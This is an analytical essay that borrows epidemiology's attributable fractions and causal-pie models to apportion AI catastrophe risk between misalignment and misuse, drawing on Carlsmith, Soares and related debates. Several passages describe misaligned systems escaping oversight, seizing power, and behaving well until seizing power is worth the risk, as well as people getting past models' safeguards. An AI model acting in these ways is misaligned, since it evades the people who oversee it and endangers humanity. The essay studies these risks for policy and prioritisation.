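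Finally, anyone making the claim has to state their assumptions about the rest of the world, including how good oversight and safeguards are, how common malicious actors are, and whether people respond as the danger grows. Ord's estimate of one in six already allows for substantial efforts to reduce the risks, and he says it would have been considerably higher if he had assumed business as usual. Since a share depends on the total risk, two forecasters who differ in these assumptions can disagree about misalignment's share even if they agree about misalignment.

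The forecaster who said "60%" could state the claim more precisely: "I think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment by 2100, allowing for the precautions I expect people to take. If every highly capable system had the aims its developers and users intended, and malicious people, safeguards and society's defenses were as I now expect, I would put the chance at 4%."

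## How does causing a catastrophe differ from making the difference to whether it happens?

The forecaster's restated claim compares how many catastrophes happen in the world as it is with how many would happen without misalignment. The difference may not equal the number that misaligned systems would cause, because one cause can act before another that would have led to a catastrophe anyway. Smith and Jones, for example, committed a crime that their gang would have carried out without them.

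### Etiologic cases and excess cases

In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) imagine a soldier at the Battle of the Somme. A machine-gun bullet kills him instantly, ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The bullet caused his death whether the shell would have killed him or he would have survived it and lived another 70 years. But if the shell would have killed him, the bullet made no difference to whether he survived the battle.

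In their terms, a case is etiologic if the exposure helped to produce it. It is an excess case if it would not have occurred by the end of the stated period without the exposure. When an exposure never prevents the disease, there are three possibilities for an exposed person who falls ill during the period:

| What the exposure did | When the person would have fallen ill without it | Etiologic case? | Excess case? |
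|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At the same time | No | No |
| Brought the illness forward | Later, but within the period | Yes | No |
| Made the difference | After the period, or never | Yes | Yes |

Every excess case is etiologic, because removing something that played no part in an illness would not have prevented it. But the cases in the middle row are etiologic without being excess. The excess fraction is the number of people in the bottom row divided by all cases, and the etiologic fraction adds the middle row to the numerator. So the etiologic fraction is never smaller than the excess fraction, and it can be much larger.

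Rabies shows how far the etiologic fraction and the excess fraction can differ. Before modern life support, everyone who developed rabies of the nervous system died of it, so its etiologic fraction for deaths among these people was 100%. But for victims born in 1860, the excess fraction for deaths within 120 years of infection is zero, because all of them would have died by then without rabies.

Greenland and Robins found that textbooks used "attributable fraction" for both the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction. Rothman's 1986 textbook gives one explanation that fits the excess fraction and, on the same page or the next, another that fits the etiologic fraction.

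### Why ordinary data reveal only the excess fraction

Suppose soldiers are exposed to radiation from a nuclear weapons test, and 24 of them develop leukemia within 20 years. A perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have developed it in that time without the radiation. The excess fraction is therefore 6/24, or 25%. Greenland and Robins give two biological explanations that fit these numbers.

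In the first scenario, the radiation ages everyone by five years with respect to leukemia, so each case occurs five years early. Six of the 24 cases occurred in the last five years of the 20-year period, and without the radiation they would have occurred after it ended. The other 18 would still have occurred within the period, but later. The radiation contributed to all 24 cases, so the etiologic fraction is 100%.

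In the second explanation, the radiation causes mutations in six soldiers, who develop leukemia as a result. It has no effect on anyone else, including the other 18 who develop leukemia, so the etiologic fraction is 25%, the same as the excess fraction.

The comparison group shows that 18 soldiers would have fallen ill anyway, but not how many of those 18 the radiation affected. A larger study would have the same problem, because finding the etiologic fraction requires knowing how radiation causes leukemia.

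When the excess fraction is positive, it is a lower bound for the etiologic fraction, as Suzuki and Yamamoto (2023) explain in *Attributable fraction and related measures*. For the forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with misalignment and 4% without it, the etiologic fraction is therefore at least 60%. It could be as high as 100% if misaligned systems would also cause a catastrophe first in the futures where something else would have caused one later.

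### The same distinction in pies

Vineis and Kriebel (2006) point out in *Causal models in epidemiology* that pie diagrams do not show when anything happens. Gatto and Campbell add timing by asking which pie a person completes first. A case is etiologic if the first completed pie contains the exposure. It is also an excess case if, by the end of the period, the person would not have completed any pie that lacks the exposure.

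They illustrate this with an invented study of liver cancer. It follows 100 pairs of people for 12 years. The two members of each pair are identical except that one lacks a gene called GSTm1. There are two causal pies for the cancer. One contains the missing gene and aflatoxin, a poison produced by molds, and the other contains hepatitis C and alcohol. (Each also has some unnamed components, which everyone in the study has.)

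Five people without the gene get liver cancer, compared with three of their counterparts who have it. Two of the five complete the hepatitis pie first, so the missing gene plays no part in their cancer. Another two complete the gene pie and would otherwise have stayed free of cancer throughout the study. The fifth gets cancer from the gene pie after four years, but would otherwise have got it from the hepatitis pie after eight.

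The missing gene therefore helped to cause three of the five cases, an etiologic fraction of 60%, but made the difference in only two, an excess fraction of 40%. The study would yield the 40%, because it compares five cases with three. Using yearly rates instead of 12-year risks would not reveal the 60%, since the ratio between the two groups would still be about 1.7. The ratio would be 2.5 if it counted every case the missing gene helped to cause.

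Poole (2010), in *How many are affected?*, doubts that causal pies are needed to show this. The fifth person's two potential outcomes are cancer after four years without the gene and cancer after eight years with it, and comparing them is enough to show that the missing gene did harm. Poole also objects that calling the case redundant hides how much the classification depends on the study period the investigator chooses. In a six-year study, the same person would have been an excess case.

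Another objection is that if this person had completed the hepatitis pie after eight years, there should have been a second cancer, but the example allows only one. Poole concludes that some component of that pie must have been missing. Human extinction raises the same problem, because if a misaligned system killed everyone in 2060, no malicious actor could complete the misuse pie in 2070. The claim that misuse would have caused the catastrophe later is about a world without the takeover.

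Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) reply in *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary* that a simplification is legitimate if dropping it would leave the argument unchanged. They agree that potential outcomes are enough to distinguish etiologic from excess cases. But potential outcomes do not explain why some populations have many people in the middle row of the table and others have few. Explaining that requires knowing which causal pies exist and how common their components are.

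Poole is right that the definitions need only two dates. The objection about the second cancer is a useful warning against talking as if both pies had been completed. But the worked example shows that the reply is also right.

### Which pie comes first in the worked example

The worked example specifies which components are present by the end of the century, but not when each one appears. This is enough to calculate the excess fraction for misalignment, but only enough to set limits on the etiologic fraction.

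At q = 0.2, there are 3,500 catastrophes. They can be sorted by whether the misuse pie, the only one without misalignment (M), was complete and whether either of the others was:

| Components present, besides K and D | Catastrophes | Complete pies | Did misalignment help to cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and O, without A | 500 | Takeover | Yes |
| M and A, without S | 2,000 | Joint, and sometimes takeover | Yes |
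| M, A and S | 500 | Joint and misuse, and sometimes takeover | Only if a pie with M came first |
| A and S, without M | 500 | Misuse | No |

Misalignment certainly helped cause the 2,500 catastrophes in the first two rows and certainly did not help cause the 500 in the last. If the misuse pie always came first in the third row, misalignment's etiologic fraction would be 2,500/3,500, or 71%. If a pie containing misalignment always came first there, the fraction would be 3,000/3,500, or 86%.

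In the third row, whether misalignment contributes depends on the order in which the components appear. If a misaligned system appears last, the misuse pie is already complete and the system comes too late to contribute. If the safeguards fail last, a pie containing misalignment is already complete. If the dangerous capability (K) appears last, it completes all the pies at once, because they all need it. An analyst would then have to choose a rule for ties, but the answer would still lie between 71% and 86%.

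The same calculation gives these limits for the other values of q:

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 3,500 | 5,000 | 6,500 |
| Misalignment certainly helped to cause | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Depends on which pie came first | 500 | 1,250 | 2,000 |
| **Etiologic fraction** | **71% to 86%** | **50% to 75%** | **38% to 69%** |

The lower limit is always the excess fraction. The range widens from 14 to 31 percentage points as defenses get worse, because failed safeguards complete the misuse pie in more of the futures that also contain misaligned systems. Gatto and colleagues say that potential outcomes alone cannot provide this kind of explanation.

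The upper limit on misalignment's etiologic fraction equals the share of catastrophes in which misalignment is present, but only because the model includes the joint pie. Without that pie, at q = 0.2, misalignment would be present in 74% of catastrophes, but its etiologic fraction would be between 47% and 53%.

The limits for misuse, meaning the presence of a malicious actor (A), are the same as those for misalignment, by symmetry. At q = 0.8, the two excess fractions sum to only 77%, because neither counts the 1,600 catastrophes that would still have happened if either cause alone had been removed. The two etiologic fractions together count every catastrophe at least once, because whichever pie was completed first contained misalignment, a malicious actor or both, and they sum to at least 102%.

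A factor can help cause most catastrophes even when removing it would lead to more of them. In the earlier variation where aligned systems were so willing to help malicious people that the probability of failed safeguards rose from 0.2 to 0.8, the excess fraction for misalignment was −14%. But the world with misalignment still has the same 3,500 catastrophes as before, and misalignment still helps cause between 71% and 86% of them. Someone who knew only the etiologic fraction might expect solving alignment to remove most of the danger, but in this case it would increase the danger.

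### How the length of the period matters

To see the effect of time, suppose that takeover and misuse are the only routes to catastrophe and are independent. As long as no catastrophe has happened, the takeover pie is completed at a constant rate of 3% a year and the misuse pie at 2% a year. These rates are invented, like the numbers in the worked example.

If a catastrophe happens, the chance that takeover caused it is 3/(3 + 2), or 60%. This is takeover's etiologic fraction, and it is the same over any period.

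The excess fraction depends on how much time misuse has to cause the catastrophes that takeover would otherwise have caused first. The two rates add up to 5% a year, so the chance of a catastrophe within t years is 1 − e^(−0.05t). Without takeovers it would be 1 − e^(−0.02t). The excess fraction is the difference between these chances divided by the first:

excess fraction for takeover = (e^(−0.02t) − e^(−0.05t)) / (1 − e^(−0.05t))

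| Period | Chance of catastrophe | Chance without takeovers | Excess fraction | Etiologic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 39.3% | 18.1% | 54% | 60% |
| 50 years | 91.8% | 63.2% | 31% | 60% |
| 100 years | 99.3% | 86.5% | 13% | 60% |

Out of 10,000 such futures, about 5,500 would have a takeover within 50 years. In about 2,650 of those, misuse would have caused a catastrophe later in the same 50 years if the takeover had not happened. Two forecasters could agree completely about both dangers and still report shares of 54% and 31%, because one was considering the next 10 years and the other the next 50.

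The 60% depends on the two routes being separate. Greenland and Robins describe an exposure that halves the remaining life of everyone exposed to it. Suppose, similarly, that misaligned systems never take over by themselves but make every misuse catastrophe arrive in two fifths of the time it would otherwise have taken. The chances of catastrophe with and without misalignment, and therefore the excess fractions, would be exactly those in the table. But misalignment would have hastened every catastrophe, so its etiologic fraction would be 100%.

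This also shows that comparing yearly rates can mislead. In both versions, the rate is 5% with misalignment and 2% without it, so misalignment accounts for (5 − 2)/5, or 60%, of the rate. That share equals the etiologic fraction in the first version but is far below it in the second. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* calls it a common fallacy to treat this share as the probability that an exposure caused a particular case, a mistake that matters in court.

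### Which fraction answers which question

A government that wants to know how many catastrophes it could prevent by solving alignment needs the excess fraction for the period it cares about. Greenland and Robins give the example of oxytocin, a drug used in childbirth. If the question is whether the drug increases the number of deaths during delivery, it doesn't matter whether the drug hastened some deaths that would have happened before delivery ended anyway.

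We need the etiologic fraction to explain a catastrophe or assign blame for it. If a company's misaligned system caused a catastrophe in 2060, the company could hardly excuse itself by showing that a malicious actor would have caused one in 2070. Greenland and Robins make a similar point about homelessness. Some people who freeze to death on the street might soon have died of the effects of alcoholism even if someone had given them a bed, but homelessness still caused their deaths, and a society has reason to care about that.

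For a single event, it may be easier to establish what caused it than what would have happened otherwise. Epidemiologists usually cannot tell from a tumor which causal pie produced it, so they compare groups, which gives them the excess fraction. But someone investigating an AI incident might be able to trace it through computer logs, much as Mackie's fire investigators traced a fire to a short circuit. In the worked example at q = 0.2, misalignment made the difference in 2,500 of the 3,000 catastrophes where it was present, or 83% (the "probability of necessity" in causal inference). An investigator could learn from logs that a particular catastrophe began with a misaligned system and still not know whether it was one of the 2,500.

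Neither the etiologic fraction nor the excess fraction measures how much sooner a catastrophe happened. Tay-Sachs disease kills in early childhood, while people with the gene for Huntington's disease usually live well into adulthood. The etiologic fraction for death is close to 100% among people with either condition, although Tay-Sachs takes far more years of life. The excess fraction at age 20 would differ between them, but only because 20 happens to fall between the usual ages of death.

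When timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring the delay directly, as epidemiologists do when they estimate years of life lost. With the constant rates above, the average wait for a catastrophe is 20 years, and without takeovers it would be 50. Preventing takeovers would therefore delay catastrophe by 30 years on average, even though it would prevent only 13% of the catastrophes in a century. The average delay is the same in the version where misaligned systems only hasten misuse, so we can calculate it without knowing which version is true.

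An average delay does not show how many cases the cause affected. In the liver cancer study, the 100 people without the gene lost a total of 20 cancer-free years because they lacked it. Poole notes that this could mean five people losing an average of four years each, four losing five, or three losing almost seven. (Poole says that the first was correct, but in Gatto and Campbell's account only three of the five were affected.) Morfeld (2004) shows in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* that even an ideal study cannot determine how many of the lost years are due to one particular cause of death, such as lung cancer, without untestable assumptions. Similarly, if a forecaster gives two sets of dates for an AI catastrophe, with and without misalignment, we can work out how much time solving alignment would gain on average, but not how many of the catastrophes would be takeovers.

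## What if several routes to AI catastrophe are complete at once?

If a misaligned system and a malicious actor have each completed a causal pie, stopping one does not prevent the catastrophe. Such overdetermination takes two forms. In pre-emption, one pie is complete first and causes the outcome before the other can, as the bullet did at the Somme. In simultaneous overdetermination, both pies become complete at the same moment, as with the lightning and the cigarette in Mackie's barn.

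Suppose a misaligned system escapes oversight and causes a catastrophe in March. Elsewhere, a group that wants to cause a catastrophe has got past another model's safeguards and would have done so in June. The takeover pre-empts the misuse. Now suppose instead that developers have failed to align or oversee their systems, and the group has a way past the safeguards, but no model is yet capable of global damage. When a developer releases one that is, it supplies the last slice (K) of both pies at once.

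Gatto and Campbell treat this kind of tie as possible only when the pies share their last slice or a single event supplies the last slice of each. A war that disrupted both oversight and safeguards would be such an event.

If the first route triggers the second, the second is not a true backup. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) describes misaligned systems that behave well long after deployment because seizing power is not yet worth the risk. They might try to seize it once other misaligned systems had disrupted civilization badly enough. Removing those other systems could then prevent both attempts, so the catastrophe would not be overdetermined.

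### What makes overdetermination common

Two pies are more often complete together when their components are widespread and when the pies share components. Gatto and Campbell illustrate this with people already exposed to some cause. One pie requires the exposure and component 1, and another requires components 2 and 3. If each numbered component is present in 40% of people, independently of the others, then both pies are complete in 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of them. If component 2 is instead present in 60%, this rises to 9.6%.

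If the other pie instead needs components 1 and 4, an exposed person with those two components has both pies. At 40% each, that is 16% of people. The last two columns of the table follow from the same assumptions.

| Pies an exposed person could complete | People with both pies | People who fall ill | Share of cases with both pies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure + 1, or 2 + 3 | 6.4% | 49.6% | 13% |
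| The same, with component 2 at 60% | 9.6% | 54.4% | 18% |
| Exposure + 1, or 1 + 4 | 16% | 40% | 40% |

With a shared component, fewer people fall ill, but a much larger share of the cases have a backup.

Common components have the same effect in the worked example, where the takeover and misuse pies are both complete in 100 futures at q = 0.2 and in 1,600 at q = 0.8.

A common cause of two different slices has a similar effect. If oversight and safeguards always failed together, there would be 500 overdetermined futures at q = 0.2 instead of 100. The total number of catastrophes and the shares of misalignment and misuse would stay the same, so nobody could detect the extra overdetermination from those figures.

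### Five developers and a 9% excuse

Overdetermination matters most when many similar causes could each be enough. If five AI developers each have an independent 30% chance of completing a takeover pie by a certain date, the chance that none does is 0.7⁵, or 16.8%, so the total risk is 83.2%. If one developer shut down and nothing else changed, the risk would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76.0%. That developer's share of the risk is therefore (83.2 − 76.0)/83.2, or 9%.

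All five developers have the same share, and their shares sum to 43%. The remaining 57% of the risk comes from futures in which two or more developers complete a pie, so no single developer makes the difference. Yet removing all five removes the whole risk:

| Developers remaining | Risk | Reduction from removing the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83.2% | |
| 4 | 76.0% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | 65.7% | 10.3 points |
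| 2 | 51.0% | 14.7 points |
| 1 | 30.0% | 21.0 points |
| 0 | 0% | 30.0 points |

An executive at one of these companies could truthfully say, "We account for only 9% of the risk." If the company has no influence over the others, that figure correctly measures how much of the risk it would remove by shutting down. Even so, 7 percentage points is a large reduction in the chance of a catastrophe.

The 9% is much weaker as an excuse. All five companies could offer it, and then nobody would be responsible for most of the risk. The figure is also small only because the other companies are dangerous. With the same 30% chance of a takeover, this company's share would be 100% if it were the only developer and about 1% if it were one of ten such developers. The company completes a takeover pie in 36% of the catastrophes, and under the NESS test it would count as a cause even if others had completed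 theirs too.

The calculation also assumes that the other companies would behave as before. Carlsmith argues that incautious developers who use risky systems pressure cautious ones to do the same. If one company's withdrawal eased that pressure and lowered the others' chances to 25% each, the total risk would fall to 68%, and the withdrawal would have removed 18% of the original risk. If the others instead took over its staff and customers and their chances rose to 35% each, the total risk would fall only to 82%.

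### Many conditions or many routes?

Researchers disagree about whether AI catastrophe is conjunctive or disjunctive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a conjunctive model as one in which several conditions must occur together, so the disaster can be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

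Carlsmith's report is the best-known conjunctive account. It divides the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, gives each a probability assuming that the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave his own rough probabilities for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021).

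| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the value of power | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
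| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** |

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Both columns multiply the probabilities of the same six premises, so the format alone cannot explain the gap. The columns differ most on how hard alignment is and whether people could contain a serious failure.

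Soares nevertheless thinks the format pulls estimates down. People who want to seem reasonable tend to give each uncertain step a probability of around 50%. Three such steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy. The same habit pushes estimates up when any one of the uncertain events would be enough, giving 98.4% for six events.

Soares suggested also trying an argument in which *survival* requires several conditions. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival would be 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. For instance, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve an easy alignment problem.

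*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses a July 2022 post by Soares as its example of a disjunctive account. Soares argues that many things have to go right. For example, researchers must solve alignment, and the organizations building AI must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one. Failure at any of these points could be enough for ruin.

Each of these failures is only part of a causal pie, however. An organization that mistakes a fake solution for a real one does no harm unless someone also builds a powerful system. Soares takes the building of such a system for granted, as part of what Mackie would call the causal field, whereas Carlsmith gives it a probability of 65%.

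The causal-pie model contains both structures, since each pie is a conjunction of slices and the set of pies is a disjunction. Survival has the same mixed structure. In the worked example, the absence of either K or D is enough to prevent a catastrophe. When both are present, survival requires one of three combinations:

- no misalignment and no malicious actor
- no misalignment and working safeguards against misuse
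- no malicious actor and working oversight

A single slice can also be filled in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) describes the claim that AI could quickly outperform humans in science and engineering as disjunctive, because AI has many advantages that would each suffice, such as speed or mathematical ability. In the worked example, there would then be many ways to obtain K, but each would still need the other slices of a pie to cause a catastrophe. A long list of ways to build a dangerous system is evidence that such a system will exist, but not that it will be misaligned.

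Carlsmith's six premises describe something close to one pie. He calls the resulting probability a lower bound, since someone might build the kind of AI system he describes out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. His estimate also leaves out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, so it doesn't cover all the risk from AI. But he doubts that scenarios outside his premises make up half of the risk from power-seeking AI. He also maintains that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterward, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

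The dispute continued after the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the stages leave out other routes. He said that people might misuse an aligned system, that a single power-hungry system might hold humanity hostage even if most others were aligned, or that people might gradually lose power through competition with AI.

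The blogger had separately estimated the risk from misuse at 8%. Adding that pie brings the total to about 10%, four times the figure from the five stages.

Harms also gives an example in which multiplying stages exaggerates the danger. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each of them. Someone who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%. Giving every year the same 99% and multiplying them together yields a 37% chance of survival, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

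### When the routes depend on each other

Sienicki and Sienicki describe their pathways to catastrophe as neither mutually exclusive nor independent, and say that combining them into one figure would require explicit treatment of the overlap. Dependence matters both to people who multiply conditions and to people who list routes. Suppose there are six events, each with a 50% chance:

| | Catastrophe needs all six | Catastrophe needs any one |
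|---|---|---|
| The events are independent | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| They always occur together | 50% | 50% |

A common cause therefore makes catastrophe more likely under a conjunctive argument and less likely under a disjunctive one. Soares relies on the first effect when he says that if the early stages of a scenario happen, their cause probably makes the later ones more likely too. Carlsmith agrees in principle and names general civilizational incompetence as a possible common cause, but he sees little direct connection between how hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives.

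The same reasoning applies to survival. Soares acknowledges that a world competent enough to solve one of the problems would be more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances.

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. It considers a civilization facing N independent threats and treats every survival rate for each threat as equally likely at the outset. The chance of surviving any one threat is then 1 in 2, and the chance of surviving all of them is 1 in 2ᴺ, or 1 in 64 for six threats. Splitting one threat into two and treating both the same way would halve the calculated chance of survival, although the world would be no more dangerous.

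Dependence would also change the results for the five developers. They might all use similar alignment methods, which either work or do not. In the middle row of the table, the methods work perfectly in half of all futures, and in the other half each developer has a 60% chance of a takeover. Each developer's overall chance is 30% in every row.

| How the developers' takeovers are related | Total risk | Risk without one developer | Share per developer | Sum of the five shares |
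|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83.2% | 76.0% | 8.7% | 43.3% |
| Linked by their alignment methods | 49.5% | 48.7% | 1.6% | 7.8% |
| All occur or none does | 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

Total risk and each developer's share of it both fall as the takeovers become more closely linked. In the last row, every developer could truthfully claim to account for none of the risk, because whenever one completes a takeover pie, the other four do too.

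Routes can also affect each other through people's responses. Carlsmith thinks that a serious but contained failure could lead to product recalls, regulation and international agreements, which would make later failures less likely. Soares expects governments to waste such a warning. He predicts that they will not end research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 did trillions of dollars of damage. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but cites the reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Three Mile Island, as evidence on the other side. If Carlsmith is right, treating successive failures as independent overstates the total risk.

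A measure that makes one route to catastrophe less likely can make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted organizations. This could keep the models away from malicious people, but it could also concentrate power among those who still had access. A government that counted only the misuse it prevented would overestimate how much safer the restriction had made the world.

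## Can blocking one shared cause prevent most AI catastrophes?

All three causal pies in the worked example contain a dangerous capability (K) and weak societal defenses (D). If either were absent, no pie could be complete and no catastrophe would happen, so K and D each have an excess fraction of 100% at every value of q. Misalignment's share was 71% at q = 0.2 and lower at the other values. In theory, the best target is a component common to all the pies.

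### Why one slice can be enough

Rothman and Greenland point out that a change of diet can prevent the harm from phenylketonuria, which many people think of as purely genetic. The gene variants and the diet each have an excess fraction of 100%. Doctors work on the diet because it is the slice of the causal pie they can change.

Blocking a component stops only the pies that contain it. Perfect alignment would prevent takeovers, for example, but not all misuse. Blocking a component of every pie would also stop routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of, which matters because any list of routes for AI is probably incomplete. But saying that a component is in every pie means making a claim about those unknown routes too. For instance, a fairly simple AI system might raise a false alarm that starts a nuclear war, which a ban on more advanced systems would not prevent.

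Doctors can also test newborns for phenylketonuria and restrict protein only for the few who have the disease, but nobody has a test that shows which future we are in. At q = 0.2, removing K from all 10,000 futures would prevent 3,500 catastrophes, but it would also take the capability away from 6,500 futures that would have been safe with it.

### Halving one cause or removing another

Completely removing a shared component would be hard. Suppose instead that society builds defenses that always work, but builds them in only half of the futures, and that whether it builds them is independent of everything else. This halves the number of catastrophes at any value of q. The table shows the number and share of catastrophes that this and other changes would prevent.

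| Change | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve weak defenses (D) | 1,750 (50%) | 2,500 (50%) | 3,250 (50%) |
| Remove misalignment (M) | 2,500 (71%) | 2,500 (50%) | 2,500 (38%) |
| Halve misalignment | 1,250 (36%) | 1,250 (25%) | 1,250 (19%) |
| Perfect oversight (no O) | 500 (14%) | 1,250 (25%) | 2,000 (31%) |
| Perfect oversight and safeguards (no O or S) | 1,000 (29%) | 2,500 (50%) | 4,000 (62%) |

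Halving D prevents more catastrophes than eliminating misalignment at q = 0.8, but fewer at q = 0.2. When oversight and safeguards are poor, many catastrophes would happen even without misalignment, and strong societal defenses can stop those as well.

Improving oversight and safeguards enough to lower q from 0.8 to 0.2 would prevent 3,000 of 6,500 catastrophes, or 46%. Misalignment's share would rise from 38% to 71%, although removing misalignment would still prevent 2,500 catastrophes. Halving D would leave misalignment's share unchanged, but removing misalignment would then prevent only 1,250 catastrophes, because the stronger defenses would already have stopped the other 1,250.

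### How engineers rank components

Engineers face the same choice when they decide which parts of a reactor to improve first. They rank the parts with importance measures, some of which are attributable fractions under other names.

Rausand's *Component Importance* defines the Fussell-Vesely measure as the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component is complete, given that the system has failed. In the causal-pie model, this is the share of catastrophes in which some pie containing the component is complete, even if another pie was completed first. The measure is therefore an upper limit on the etiologic fraction.

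Criticality importance, which is the same as the excess fraction, is the probability that repairing the component would get the failed system working again. The Birnbaum measure is the risk if the component is certainly present minus the risk if it is certainly absent. Risk reduction worth is the current risk divided by the risk without the component.

| Measure | M, q = 0.2 | M, q = 0.8 | D, q = 0.2 | D, q = 0.8 |
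|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely | 86% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| Criticality importance | 71% | 38% | 100% | 100% |
| Birnbaum | 50 points | 50 points | 35 points | 65 points |
| Risk reduction worth | 3.5 | 1.6 | Undefined | Undefined |

These names are used as inconsistently as those in epidemiology. A glossary from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, defines Fussell-Vesely as the relative reduction in risk when a component's probability falls to zero, which is the excess fraction. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2024), in *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches*, show that the two definitions agree under an approximation that ignores overlaps between cut sets. The approximation is reasonable when failures are rare. If misalignment and malicious actors were each present in only 1% of futures, the two figures for misalignment at q = 0.2 would be 51.2% and 50.7%.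 The figures are far apart in the worked example because its causes are common. Bäckström and colleagues, who work for a company that makes fault-tree software, recommend the excess fraction for setting priorities.

Halving D sometimes prevents more catastrophes than removing M because D sometimes has the higher Birnbaum measure. Both changes lower a probability by 50 percentage points, D's from 100% to 50% and M's from 50% to zero. Each point cut from M's probability prevents 50 catastrophes whether q is 0.2 or 0.8, while each point cut from D's prevents 35 at q = 0.2 and 65 at q = 0.8. The Birnbaum measure does not depend on how common the component is. Multiplying it by the component's probability and dividing by the total risk gives the excess fraction.

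Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined risk reduction worth to help set priorities among the safety features of nuclear plants. It equals 1/(1 − excess fraction). Laitonen and Niemelä (2014) state this relationship in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, using the regulator's sense of Fussell-Vesely. A shared component has an excess fraction of 1, so the formula divides by zero, and Rausand treats the result as undefined. None of the four measures can rank K against D, because both are in every pie and every future. Choosing between them requires knowing the cost of changing each one.

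These measures can also make a defense that already works look unimportant. At q = 0.2, perfect oversight would prevent only 14% of catastrophes, but losing oversight altogether would raise the number from 3,500 to 5,500, an increase of 57%. Engineers measure this effect with risk achievement worth, which divides the risk if a component has certainly failed by the present risk. Here it is 1.57. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, regulators commonly use it alongside Fussell-Vesely.

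### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI. They describe four main possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
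- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. It is 66% if each has a 10% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% too optimistic and conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5% or so. To keep their estimate below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if both plateaus failed.

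This model is close to a single pie with four slices, so each survival story looks equally able to prevent every catastrophe. They differ once misuse is included. The plateaus would stop both takeovers and misuse, because both need a dangerous capability, but overseeing systems for bad goals of their own would not stop a person from misusing an obedient system. Suppose that each story again has a 50% chance, but that extremely powerful AI also carries an independent 20% chance of catastrophic misuse. The total risk rises from 6.25% to 10%. Perfect alignment, meaning that systems do what their users intend, would halve it to 5%. Raising the chance of a successful ban from 50% to 75% would also halve it, and a ban certain to work would eliminate it.

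A technical plateau would be welcome, but nobody can bring one about. Some skeptics argue that language models cannot learn to plan just by getting bigger, or that developers will run out of human-written text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles might matter for decades but probably not for millennia, and that millions of AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous even if none was superintelligent. The argument about planning has also weakened. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites AI systems' growing ability to complete long tasks as a sign that they are getting better at pursuing goals.

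### Halting development

A ban is the most direct way to block K. Scher and colleagues propose one led by the United States and China. Their main concern is misaligned superintelligence, but they note that a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and international instability. Targeting a shared component is appealing in practice because people who disagree about which of these dangers is the biggest could support the same policy.

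The proposal would regulate AI through computing power, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips that governments could track. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

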